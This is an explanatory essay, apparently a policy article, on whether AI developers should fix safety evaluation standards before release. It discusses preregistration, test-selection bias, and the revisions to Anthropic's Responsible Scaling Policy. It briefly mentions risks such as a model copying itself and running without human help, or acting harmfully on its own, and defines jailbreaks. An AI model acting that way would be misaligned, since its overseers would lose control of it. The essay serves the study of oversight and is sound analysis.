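# Should AI safety standards be fixed before a model is released?

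## What is fixed before a release, and what counts as a late change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge its risk by running evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. For example, they test whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Many of these companies have also published a safety framework, a policy that uses evaluations to determine whether a model has reached a level of ability the company considers dangerous, and sets out the protections the company must have in place if it has. Companies often revise these policies, sometimes within weeks of a release. Should they settle the standards for a model in advance? If they don't, who may change the standards late, in which direction and on what grounds?

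METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and that September Anthropic became the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then the European Union had brought frameworks into law through a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show compliance with its AI Act, and California had done so through a statute, SB 53. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating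 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a developer in California now risks a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for revising their policies, and Anthropic was on its ninth version by July 2026.

### From training to release

This example uses an invented model, Heron, and an invented biology test of 200 questions. Each question describes a laboratory procedure that failed, and the model has to work out why.

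Before training starts, Heron's developer first decides whether the model needs a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the large developers that make up the Forum, says that some companies use a cutoff in training computation, with exceptions for models trained mainly on biological data. Heron is a flagship model, so it needs a full assessment. During training, engineers run quick automated tests on partly trained copies. If the biology scores are well above the pattern of earlier models, the developer investigates further and may tighten security for the rest of the run.

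The main tests come near the end of training or after it. The quickest way to clear Heron, which takes days, is to compare its benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If Heron scores higher, testers examine the specific skills that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon. Troubleshooting failed laboratory work may be one such skill, which is the reason for the 200 questions. The Forum estimates that this stage takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic method, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of the real task, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources, and testers measure the difference. Such trials cost so much that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. In its capability tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because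 refusals would hide the model's capabilities.

Someone then has to decide what the scores mean. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the new laws, describes tests with score levels set beforehand. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. The final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert opinion and on how sound the tests were. That decision can be made quickly. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had evaluated an upcoming model, Astra, over "the past few days". It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most serious level of cyber ability in its framework.

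If the developer cannot rule out the danger in Heron's case, it adds safeguards, tests those too, and asks whoever has authority over the release to decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. The developer releases the model with a system card, its report on the tests and safeguards. It then monitors for misuse and tests the model again after any substantial update. Signatories of the EU code must also update their risk report on their most capable models at least every six months.

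The developer's own staff may have worked with Heron for weeks before its release, so some risks can begin before then. This hardly matters for the biology test, since amateurs with bad intentions need access to the model before they can do anything, but it matters a good deal for the risk that the model is stolen or takes harmful actions on its own.

### The parts of a standard

"The standard" for Heron is really five separate things.

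| Part | In Heron's case |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | The 200 questions, the scoring rules, and a pass mark: below 60 per cent, the average for working biologists, the developer treats the danger as ruled out |
| Capability threshold | The ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree in making and using a biological weapon |
| Safeguard requirement | Filters that block dangerous biology requests, and security that keeps criminals from stealing the model |
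| Legal scope rule | A statute that covers models above 10^26 operations of training computation; Heron took twice that |
| Procedure | The safety team reports, two named executives decide, and the board approves any change to the developer's own rules |

The first two rows, the capability threshold and the evaluation, are easy to confuse. The threshold describes what a person could do with Heron's help, and the evaluation is a practical test that stands in for it. A developer can therefore change the outcome without changing the threshold, by moving the pass mark from 60 to 70.

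Setting a threshold also involves less obvious choices, such as the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were whatever is online today, every chatbot on the market would raise it, and each new model would seem to add less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons.

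Stelling and colleagues describe the link between threshold and safeguard as an if-then pair, in which a measure of protection must reach a matching level once a measure of risk reaches a certain level. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic pairs a threshold much like Heron's with ASL-3, the level of deployment and security safeguards it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company promises protections at least that strong but reserves the right to change the specifics.

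A scope rule, by contrast, determines only whether the statute's duties apply to Heron, not whether Heron is dangerous. If the legislature raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 operations, the law would no longer cover Heron, even though its test results would be unchanged.

The procedure for changing a safety policy deserves more attention than it gets, because it determines who can alter the rest of the policy. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, in consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, requires board approval and advice from outside experts before it raises the score that triggers its full safety testing. According to METR, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them.

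Developers fix some of these parts more firmly than others. Anthropic writes down its thresholds, but since October 2024 it has not committed to particular tests. It requires a reasoned case that a model is safe and chooses the evidence as it goes. OpenAI sets score levels beforehand but also leaves room for judgment. So when a company reports that it judged a model by standards set in advance, it is useful to ask which standards it had set.

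### Three freeze points

A freeze point is the moment after which nobody may change a standard for a given model. There are three natural places to put it.

If standards are fixed before training, the developer sets them when it knows least about what the model will be able to do, and they would bind it for many months. Fixing them this early suits dangers that can arise before release. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, regardless of its release plans. Anthropic applied a pre-training standard in late 2026, when it raised the safety and security requirements for starting its next model and moved the start of training from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

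Freezing the standard before anyone sees the results protects most against bias. With 200 questions, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if Heron scores 64, people could argue about whether to give credit for partly right answers, which ambiguous questions to drop, and which biologists to compare it with. Suppose Heron really is dangerous, and there are five defensible ways to score the test, each with a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer who chose one beforehand would wrongly clear Heron 20 per cent of the time. A developer who could see all five scores before choosing would find at least one that cleared it 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5), if the five erred independently. In practice the figure would be lower, because all five score the same answers and their errors would overlap, but it would still be above 20 per cent. This can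 happen without dishonesty, because a team that hopes for a particular answer will find the arguments for it more convincing.

Scientists guard against this with preregistration: they write down the questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum says that some AI developers sometimes do the same, but that preregistration can be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it.

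It is also harder than it looks to decide what counts as "before results". Heron's developer has been running quick tests on partly trained copies for weeks, so its staff have a fair idea of how the formal evaluation will go before it begins. A freeze meant to keep out bias has to come before the first informative test, which may be well before training ends.

A freeze before release comes too late for that, because the results are already in, but it does protect planning. Security engineers, outside testers and customers need to know what they are working towards, and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and first applied the safeguards seven months later. If a government or a board added a requirement of that size a week before launch, the developer could only postpone the launch or miss the requirement.

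The parts of a standard can be fixed at different times. Heron's developer could fix the capability threshold before training and the pass mark before the first test, and leave the design of the filters open until release day.

### Which changes are late, and how they differ

A late change is one made after testing of a model has begun, or so close to release that it affects that model. Calling a change late does not mean it is wrong. Late changes range from correcting a typo in an answer key to removing an inconvenient requirement, and four questions help to tell them apart.

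It matters who made the change, because the parties have different interests. Heron's developer loses money from a delay. Its board is accountable for the same money but is less directly involved in the launch, and an outside body or a government has different interests from both.

Loosening a standard makes it easier to meet, and tightening makes it harder. The direction of a change depends on what the developer has to do afterwards, so switching to a harder test can loosen a standard. Suppose models now score so high on the 200 questions that the test no longer tells them apart or rules anything out, a condition known as saturation. Heron gets 93 per cent. The developer swaps in a much harder test and keeps the pass mark at 60, and Heron gets 41. Engineers would call the new test more demanding, and it may also be the better test, but the change is a loosening because it clears a model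 that the old test did not.

It matters whether the people who changed a standard already knew the test results. Raising the pass mark to 70 after Heron has scored 64 is different from raising it a month before the first test, even if the reasoning is identical. Outsiders can rarely find out what the people making a change knew. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude some attackers with inside access, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. Anthropic (2026) lists the change with its date on a public page, and the policy's change log gives the reasons, but the entry does not mention what test results the company had by then.

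Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment without change logs and justifications. The timing of publication also matters. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy, with the differences noted, by the day it takes effect. California's statute gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so Heron could go on sale after the change but before either is published.

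There are three main views on whether developers and governments should make late changes. One is that they should fix the standards for a model before anyone knows its results. Another is that the standards must stay open to change until release. The third is that late changes are acceptable under certain conditions, which may concern any of the four questions above.

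## The view that standards should be fixed before results are known

People who want standards fixed early tend to be researchers who study how tests mislead, or outsiders trying to hold companies to their word. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They want developers to state before testing which results would raise a model's risk level, because "perverse incentives" can otherwise lead to "goal-post shifting". *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a design for ethical checkpoints on AI systems, says that adjusting thresholds after seeing the outcomes "introduces selection bias and undermines scientific rigor". Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked in May 2025, "what does a commitment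 mean if it can be walked back without public scrutiny?"

Lovely thinks it reasonable to update a safety plan in light of new information, and the STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, lets developers reinterpret results later if they acknowledge doing so. But Lovely and McCaslin's group both treat the standard in force before the results as the default, and hold that anyone who departs from it owes an explanation.

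### Picking a test after the results

A developer could also clear Heron wrongly by choosing among whole tests, not just among scoring rules. Suppose again that Heron is dangerous, and that its developer has five defensible tests of biological ability, each of which wrongly clears a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the developer names one test beforehand, Heron has a 10 per cent chance of being cleared.

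Now suppose the developer runs all five tests and then decides which one was the most informative. The developer can clear Heron if at least one test does. Each test catches Heron with probability 0.9, so if the tests err independently, all five catch it with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. The chance that at least one clears it is therefore about 41 per cent, roughly four times the 10 per cent risk from a single test chosen in advance, even though the tests and their scores are unchanged.

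Real tests don't err independently. If engineers fail to draw out Heron's full ability, for example, it will score too low on all five. A simple model of this assumes that the five tests are all right or all wrong together a fraction r of the time, and err independently otherwise. The chance of a false clearance is then 0.10r + 0.41(1 − r), which is about 25 per cent when r is 0.5 and 16 per cent when r is 0.8. When r is 1 it falls to 10 per cent, because choosing among five tests that always agree gives the same result as using one. The value of r is hard to know for a real set of tests, since finding it would require knowing which models were in fact dangerous.

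An outsider also has less reason to trust a clearance if the developer chose the test after seeing the results, even though the announcement would read the same. Say that one in five models at this stage is dangerous, and that each test is right 90 per cent of the time for both safe and dangerous models. A model that passes a test the developer named beforehand has a 2.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the developer instead ran five independent tests and picked the best result afterwards, the chance is 9.3 per cent.

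*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which the result depended heavily on the version of the test. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a format in which each question has one right answer to pick. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, which showed clear progress where the first format had shown none. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its format to get a particular result, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. But a developer that had both sets of scores before a planned launch would have had an incentive to prefer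 the one that showed no progress.

### What registration did in medicine

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. Many countries require researchers to register a clinical trial, including the outcomes they will measure, in a public, time-stamped database before it starts. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those the researchers had named in a protocol or registry entry before the trial began. If a paper openly declared that the trial had changed its outcomes, they counted this as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons for such a change.

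Fifty-eight of the 67 trials, or 87 per cent, had undeclared discrepancies. In 13 trials, researchers left out at least one primary outcome, a main result the trial was designed to measure. Researchers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial, and declared only about one in seven of all the outcomes they added.

The 87 per cent figure does not measure bias, though, because it includes trials that merely omitted a minor outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's motives. An earlier review that they cite, covering 27 studies of outcome switching, gives more direct evidence of bias. In the median study, 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined whether switching favoured statistically significant results, and found that it did in half the trials.

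So registration has not stopped researchers from switching outcomes, but it has made it possible to count the switches by comparing papers with a dated record. Enforcement was still poor. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter it received, and its editors replied that they use their own judgment to decide which outcomes to report. An AI developer that registered its tests could probably also choose which results to report if nobody were in a position to object.

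### Promises that become costly

The second argument comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself to a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of flood relief. A government wants people not to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't help anyone who does. But if people build there anyway and the river rises, the humane choice is to help them. People expect this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when it has to be carried out. The problem also affects taxes and monetary policy, and Kydland and Prescott's work on it helped win them a Nobel Prize in 2004.

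A safety promise can fail in the same way. Before training Heron, its developer promises to delay the release if it can't rule out the danger. If customers, staff and regulators believe the promise, their trust is worth 100 to the developer, in some common unit. Heron then fails its test. A delay would cost 60 in lost sales, and the developer values the harm avoided at 40. It already has the trust, so it compares 60 with 40 and releases the model. But customers and regulators can do that sum in advance, so they never trust the promise. A developer that can't back out ends up with 100 − 60 + 40 = 80, while one that can ends up with nothing, so even by its own reckoning the developer would have been better off without the freedom to change its mind.

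A good reply is that developers release many models. A developer that breaks its promise about Heron will be trusted less when it launches its next model, and if it expects to lose enough trust, it will keep the promise even when nothing binds it. Lovely notes that reputation is the only thing at stake when a company breaks a voluntary commitment. But concern for reputation deters a company only if outsiders notice the breach, and a company that rewrites its promise first may never visibly break it.

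A binding rule can also take circumstances into account. The St. Louis Fed distinguishes rules that require the same action every time from rules that set out different responses to different situations. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a rule of the second kind. If a model triggered a test for the next level of danger and the stronger security wasn't ready, the company would pause training. If it then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would build new tests and update the policy, with board approval, before resuming training. Anthropic could therefore loosen a standard after seeing a result, but it had to keep training paused while it did so, which removes much of the temptation to loosen it.

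### Checking from outside

To check whether a developer kept to its standard, an outsider needs to know the standard, the result and which came first. If a developer can change its standard at any time, it can always truthfully report that it complied with its policy. Anthropic recognised the need for outside checks in 2023, when it wrote that its procedures were meant to "ensure verifiable compliance". In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, praised Anthropic's 2023 policy as a first step, but its top recommendations included that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

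Audits don't solve this problem. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was right. A reviewer could confirm that the board approved a change to a threshold without checking whether the model would have passed under the old one.

Reed and colleagues examined three reports that companies published with their models in spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different verdict. Anthropic gave a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower level of risk. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and all three came out before the STREAM standard that Reed and colleagues judged them by, so the finding shows what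 was normal, not that companies had refused a request. Still, readers could not tell from the reports whether the tests had any real chance of producing an unfavorable result.

### The promise to define ASL-4

The most disputed case of a company withdrawing a promise to fix standards early is Anthropic's promise about ASL-4. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how dangerous they were. Models at the time were at ASL-2, and the policy described ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic thought that if it defined every later level then, the definitions would "almost certainly not stand the test of time", so it promised to stay one level ahead: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". According to a table in the policy, this covered both the dangerous capabilities and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that would show a model getting close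 to them. This was a sensible compromise, because the tests for each level would exist before any model came near it, and nobody had to write tests for models that were years away.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL" from a class of model to a set of safeguards. It still promised to add the capability thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, and to assess any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against those thresholds before deploying it. This moved the deadline from before training to before deployment, and the promise no longer mentioned warning sign evaluations.

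On 31 March 2025 Anthropic explicitly dropped the original commitment. It explained in its change log that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining the next level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update it added the CBRN-4 threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. It left the details of those safeguards to a later update.

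Fifty-two days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Lovely reported the same day that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. That version, from 14 May, had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy did specify capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that its board must approve every change. Lovely updated the article to agree that the thresholds existed, but he said the company had also promised warning sign evaluations, which the policy didn't contain.

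The published text supports both Anthropic and the narrower charge. Anthropic published the CBRN-4 threshold seven weeks before it released Opus 4, and it concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. But a threshold without a test leaves the developer free to choose the test later, which the 2023 promise would have prevented. The word "quietly" in Lovely's headline is less fair, because Anthropic recorded the removal of the promise and the reason for it at the end of the March policy, although its main version-history page did not highlight them.

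The replacement is also harder to check, because only Anthropic knows how seriously it has reconsidered a list, while anyone could have asked whether the ASL-4 evaluations existed by a certain date.

The timing fits the economists' argument and Anthropic's explanation equally well. The promise stood for eighteen months while it required little of Anthropic, and the company removed it shortly before releasing the first model it would have applied to. But a company would also naturally find out that its levels were badly drawn when it first had to use them. An outsider can't tell from the change log what Anthropic knew about Opus 4 by 31 March, and so can't tell whether the company had learned a lesson or dropped a promise that had become inconvenient. People who favour an early freeze would say that this uncertainty is the reason to have one.

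### Preregistered AI evaluations so far

Few proposals call for preregistering tests for dangerous capabilities, and the most developed is the STREAM standard. It requires a developer to report what evidence would have changed the verdict and whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that did not register it can apparently still meet the requirement by saying so. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer sends five conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. One is that the model beats the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success by 30 percentage points. If the model meets any three, it moves up a risk level.

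Other proposals come from neighbouring areas of research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, includes an item on whether the designers publicly registered their plans before building the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for researchers to disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts they tried and on which models, and commit to a way of counting refusals. Under this template, Heron's engineers, who have been running quick tests for weeks, could still register a plan for the formal evaluation if they listed what they had already seen.

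*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is the clearest demonstration that a protocol written before a model exists can still work once the model is released. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired result, which is easy when a language model does part of the analysis and every setting can shift its answers. The researchers tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 they registered their datasets, settings and exclusion rules, and they then applied the same protocol to six models released afterwards. Those models did not exist at the time of registration, so the researchers could not have seen the results beforehand. However, the study did not concern dangerous capabilities, and the researchers had no product to launch.

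Preregistration is not yet routine in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that the field should adopt it, notes that publication venues do not require it. Researchers in other fields who have tried it mostly recommend it, but they also report more stress and longer projects. Both would burden a safety team with two weeks to test a model.

### Many tests and one judgment

Critics of the comparison with medicine point out that a drug trial is designed to answer one question and has one main outcome. A safety team has to weigh a dozen tests, expert opinions and any signs that a test went wrong, and nobody can write a formula for that in advance. Reed and colleagues accept that such judgment is harder to preregister and that developers may be justified in preferring it.

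Drug trials, however, are less simple than the objection implies. The 67 trials in the COMPare study had 97 primary outcomes and 818 secondary ones, or nearly 14 outcomes per trial in total. Having more evidence to weigh also makes the selection problem worse, because the developer has more ways to reach the answer it hopes for.

Running many tests helps a great deal if the developer decides beforehand how to combine the results. Suppose the developer of Heron runs the same five tests and clears the model only if it passes at least three. If the tests err independently, this rule clears a dangerous Heron 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single test named in advance and 41 per cent if the developer chooses a test after seeing the results. If the tests are all right or all wrong together half the time, the rule clears a dangerous Heron about 5 per cent of the time,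 compared with about 25 per cent for choosing afterwards. The five conditions in the STREAM example are a rule of this kind.

The objection is stronger for surprises. Heron might find a shortcut to a weapon that no expert had thought of while meeting only two of the five conditions, and a team that followed the rule exactly would clear it. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker form of preregistration. Before testing, the developer would publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, but it could revise its interpretation as new information came in. Readers could then compare the final judgment with what the developer had expected to find alarming, which would make it harder for the developer to pick a convenient test unnoticed. This would help much less with promises that become hard to keep, because a developer under pressure to launch could still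 revise its interpretation.

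## The view that standards must stay open to change until release

People who want standards kept open expect surprises like Heron's shortcut to a weapon, because each new frontier model can do things that nobody thought to test in the last one. Anthropic has argued for this view at the greatest length and has acted on it twice, giving up fixed tests in October 2024 and fixed safeguards for future models in February 2026.

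### From fixed tests to a reasoned case

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the 2024 change. Tests written in advance can miss new risks. They can also be too strict, flagging a model well before it becomes dangerous. And the company's most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand.

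Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. By October 2024 the company believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, so it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It also extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

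Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, rather than fixed tests. The company had to map the most likely and most harmful ways of misusing the model, and argue convincingly that it had tested for every substantial threat. It had to run tests and check that a low score reflected the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test. It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without the usual safety training. It also had to forecast how much better the model might do before the next round of testing. If the company couldn't make this case, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

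For Heron, a score of 59 on the 200 questions would no longer be enough. The developer would also have to explain why it was not worried about any other route to a weapon, which a pass mark does not require.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky (2026) in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A rule that put the burden of proof on showing danger would not have required the safeguards during those nine months.

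But Anthropic's own staff choose the evidence and write the case, and two of its executives decide whether it is good enough. Staff could therefore still pick a favourable test after seeing the results.

### What a late check can catch

Suppose that 5 of every 100 frontier models have a danger that no test written in advance covers, and that late checks, made once people have worked with the model, find 70 per cent of these dangers. A developer that checks only for what it listed beforehand would release all 5 models, while one that keeps looking and can add a requirement when it finds something would release 1.5 on average.

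Both percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If only 1 per cent of models had a danger that the standards didn't cover, and late checks found 30 per cent of those, the gain would shrink to 0.3 models in 100.

Changing standards late can also lead a developer to clear dangerous models. Suppose a further 20 of the 100 models are dangerous in ways that the tests do cover. If the developer picks the most favourable of five partly overlapping tests, it wrongly clears about 5 of these models, compared with 2 if it had named one test beforehand. Overall, the freedom to change standards lets the developer catch 3.5 dangerous models but leads it to clear about 3 more, a net gain of only about 0.5.

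This example supports only late tightening, because a late check that finds a new danger is a reason to add a safeguard, not to drop one. The case for late loosening has to rest on Anthropic's other point, that a test can be too strict. Under a fixed standard, anyone can still look for new dangers, but the developer is free to ignore what it finds.

### The 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company promised to have in place for them. Version 3.0 of the policy kept this approach for existing safeguards. For more capable future models, Anthropic had found lists of required controls "overly rigid", so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover.

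Karnofsky thinks a list of protections makes sense only when people understand the problem well enough to write a good one. They understand it at least moderately well for ASL-3, which already exists, but much less well for dangers that no model yet poses. He favors an approach like drug regulation, where a company has to show that its product is safe but has some freedom in how it does so.

The new policy has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for models that could help a well-funded team create a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. That would probably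 require the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic once expected to hold itself to that kind of security but now only recommends it.

Two new documents partly replace the old promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress toward them but does not promise to delay a model if it misses one. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, estimates the overall risk from the company's models and explains why the benefits justify it. Anthropic can therefore report a high risk and still release the model, which the old policy allowed only if Anthropic invoked an exception.

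Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to establish a high risk either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, since RAND describes its fifth security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

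A company that can't keep a promise it has made may be tempted to reinterpret it, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than an open change.

### Why one company might not want to bind itself

The central argument of version 3.0 is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so the total risk may rise if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. The old policy had committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did.

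Suppose a careful developer's users create 1 unit of risk, and each of four rivals with weaker safeguards creates 2 units from the same number of users, for a total of 9. If the careful developer pauses and its users give up AI, the total falls to 8. If they all move to the rivals, it rises to 10, because the same use is twice as dangerous there. Anthropic adds that a company that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most capable models or influence the rest of the industry.

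A pause reduces risk more if the careful developer is well ahead, because its users can't find the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this and promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one and it cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. The concern that customers will switch to a rival also applies only to misuse by customers. If the danger is theft of the model or harm inside the company, a pause removes that developer's share of the risk wherever its customers go.

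A bigger difficulty is that any developer can make the same argument if it believes it is more careful than its rivals, as most developers probably do. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", though it considered that situation likely enough to prepare for.

This argument concerns what a company should do once it knows whether a model is dangerous, while Anthropic's 2024 argument concerned how to find that out. Someone could agree that Heron's developer should replace a faulty test the week before launch and still want the developer to keep a promise to delay.

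### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. He is married to Anthropic's president. He had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and he thinks the old policy was doing harm.

Karnofsky claims that strict consequences distort the measurement. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow or pause development, possibly for years, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. People who favour fixed standards worry that a developer will change the standard to fit the result, but Karnofsky worries that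 a developer who can't do that will skew the result instead.

This is a real drawback of binding rules, reported by someone who saw it at first hand. It is also a reason to have someone else do the measuring, which would relieve the pressure without removing the consequence. Version 3.0 goes only a little way toward this. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Karnofsky says that the company has almost no experience with such reviews and that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find.

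He also argues that a promise motivates staff better when it is ambitious but achievable. He thinks the ASL-3 promise worked for this reason. Teams across the company had to cooperate to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. ASL-4 had no such effect. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves in the time available, short of something like a pause, so staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

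But the ASL-3 case also supports fixing standards before release, because Anthropic set that requirement in advance, tied it to a consequence and then met it. Karnofsky's evidence suggests that a company should choose its binding promises carefully, but it is less relevant to whether a company should make any. He concedes that it is an open question whether the Roadmap's goals will motivate people as strongly now that missing them doesn't delay anything.

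He also doesn't defend last-minute changes as such. When critics asked why Anthropic hadn't waited until it was about to miss a requirement, he replied that changing it at the "last possible moment" would look much worse to other developers than making a principled revision earlier. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not object simply because something changed.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

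Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause as promised and fall behind its rivals. It could leave the promise in place but use an exception in the old policy, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

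They still expect the change to make it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they doubt that disclosing high risk in a Risk Report would provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports. They point out that Anthropic could have bound itself in less demanding ways, such as promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could do either regardless of what its rivals did, so the collective-action argument doesn't explain why it left them out.

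### When a rival lowers its standards

The exception in the old policy is one example of a clause that ties a developer's safeguards to what its competitors do. Such clauses matter here because a rival can release a model at any time, including the week before Heron's launch.

Heron's filters block dangerous biology requests, but they also block some vaccine researchers. If a rival releases an equally capable model without filters, an attacker will use that one, and the researchers may switch to it too. Heron's filters then prevent little harm, and the developer still loses customers.

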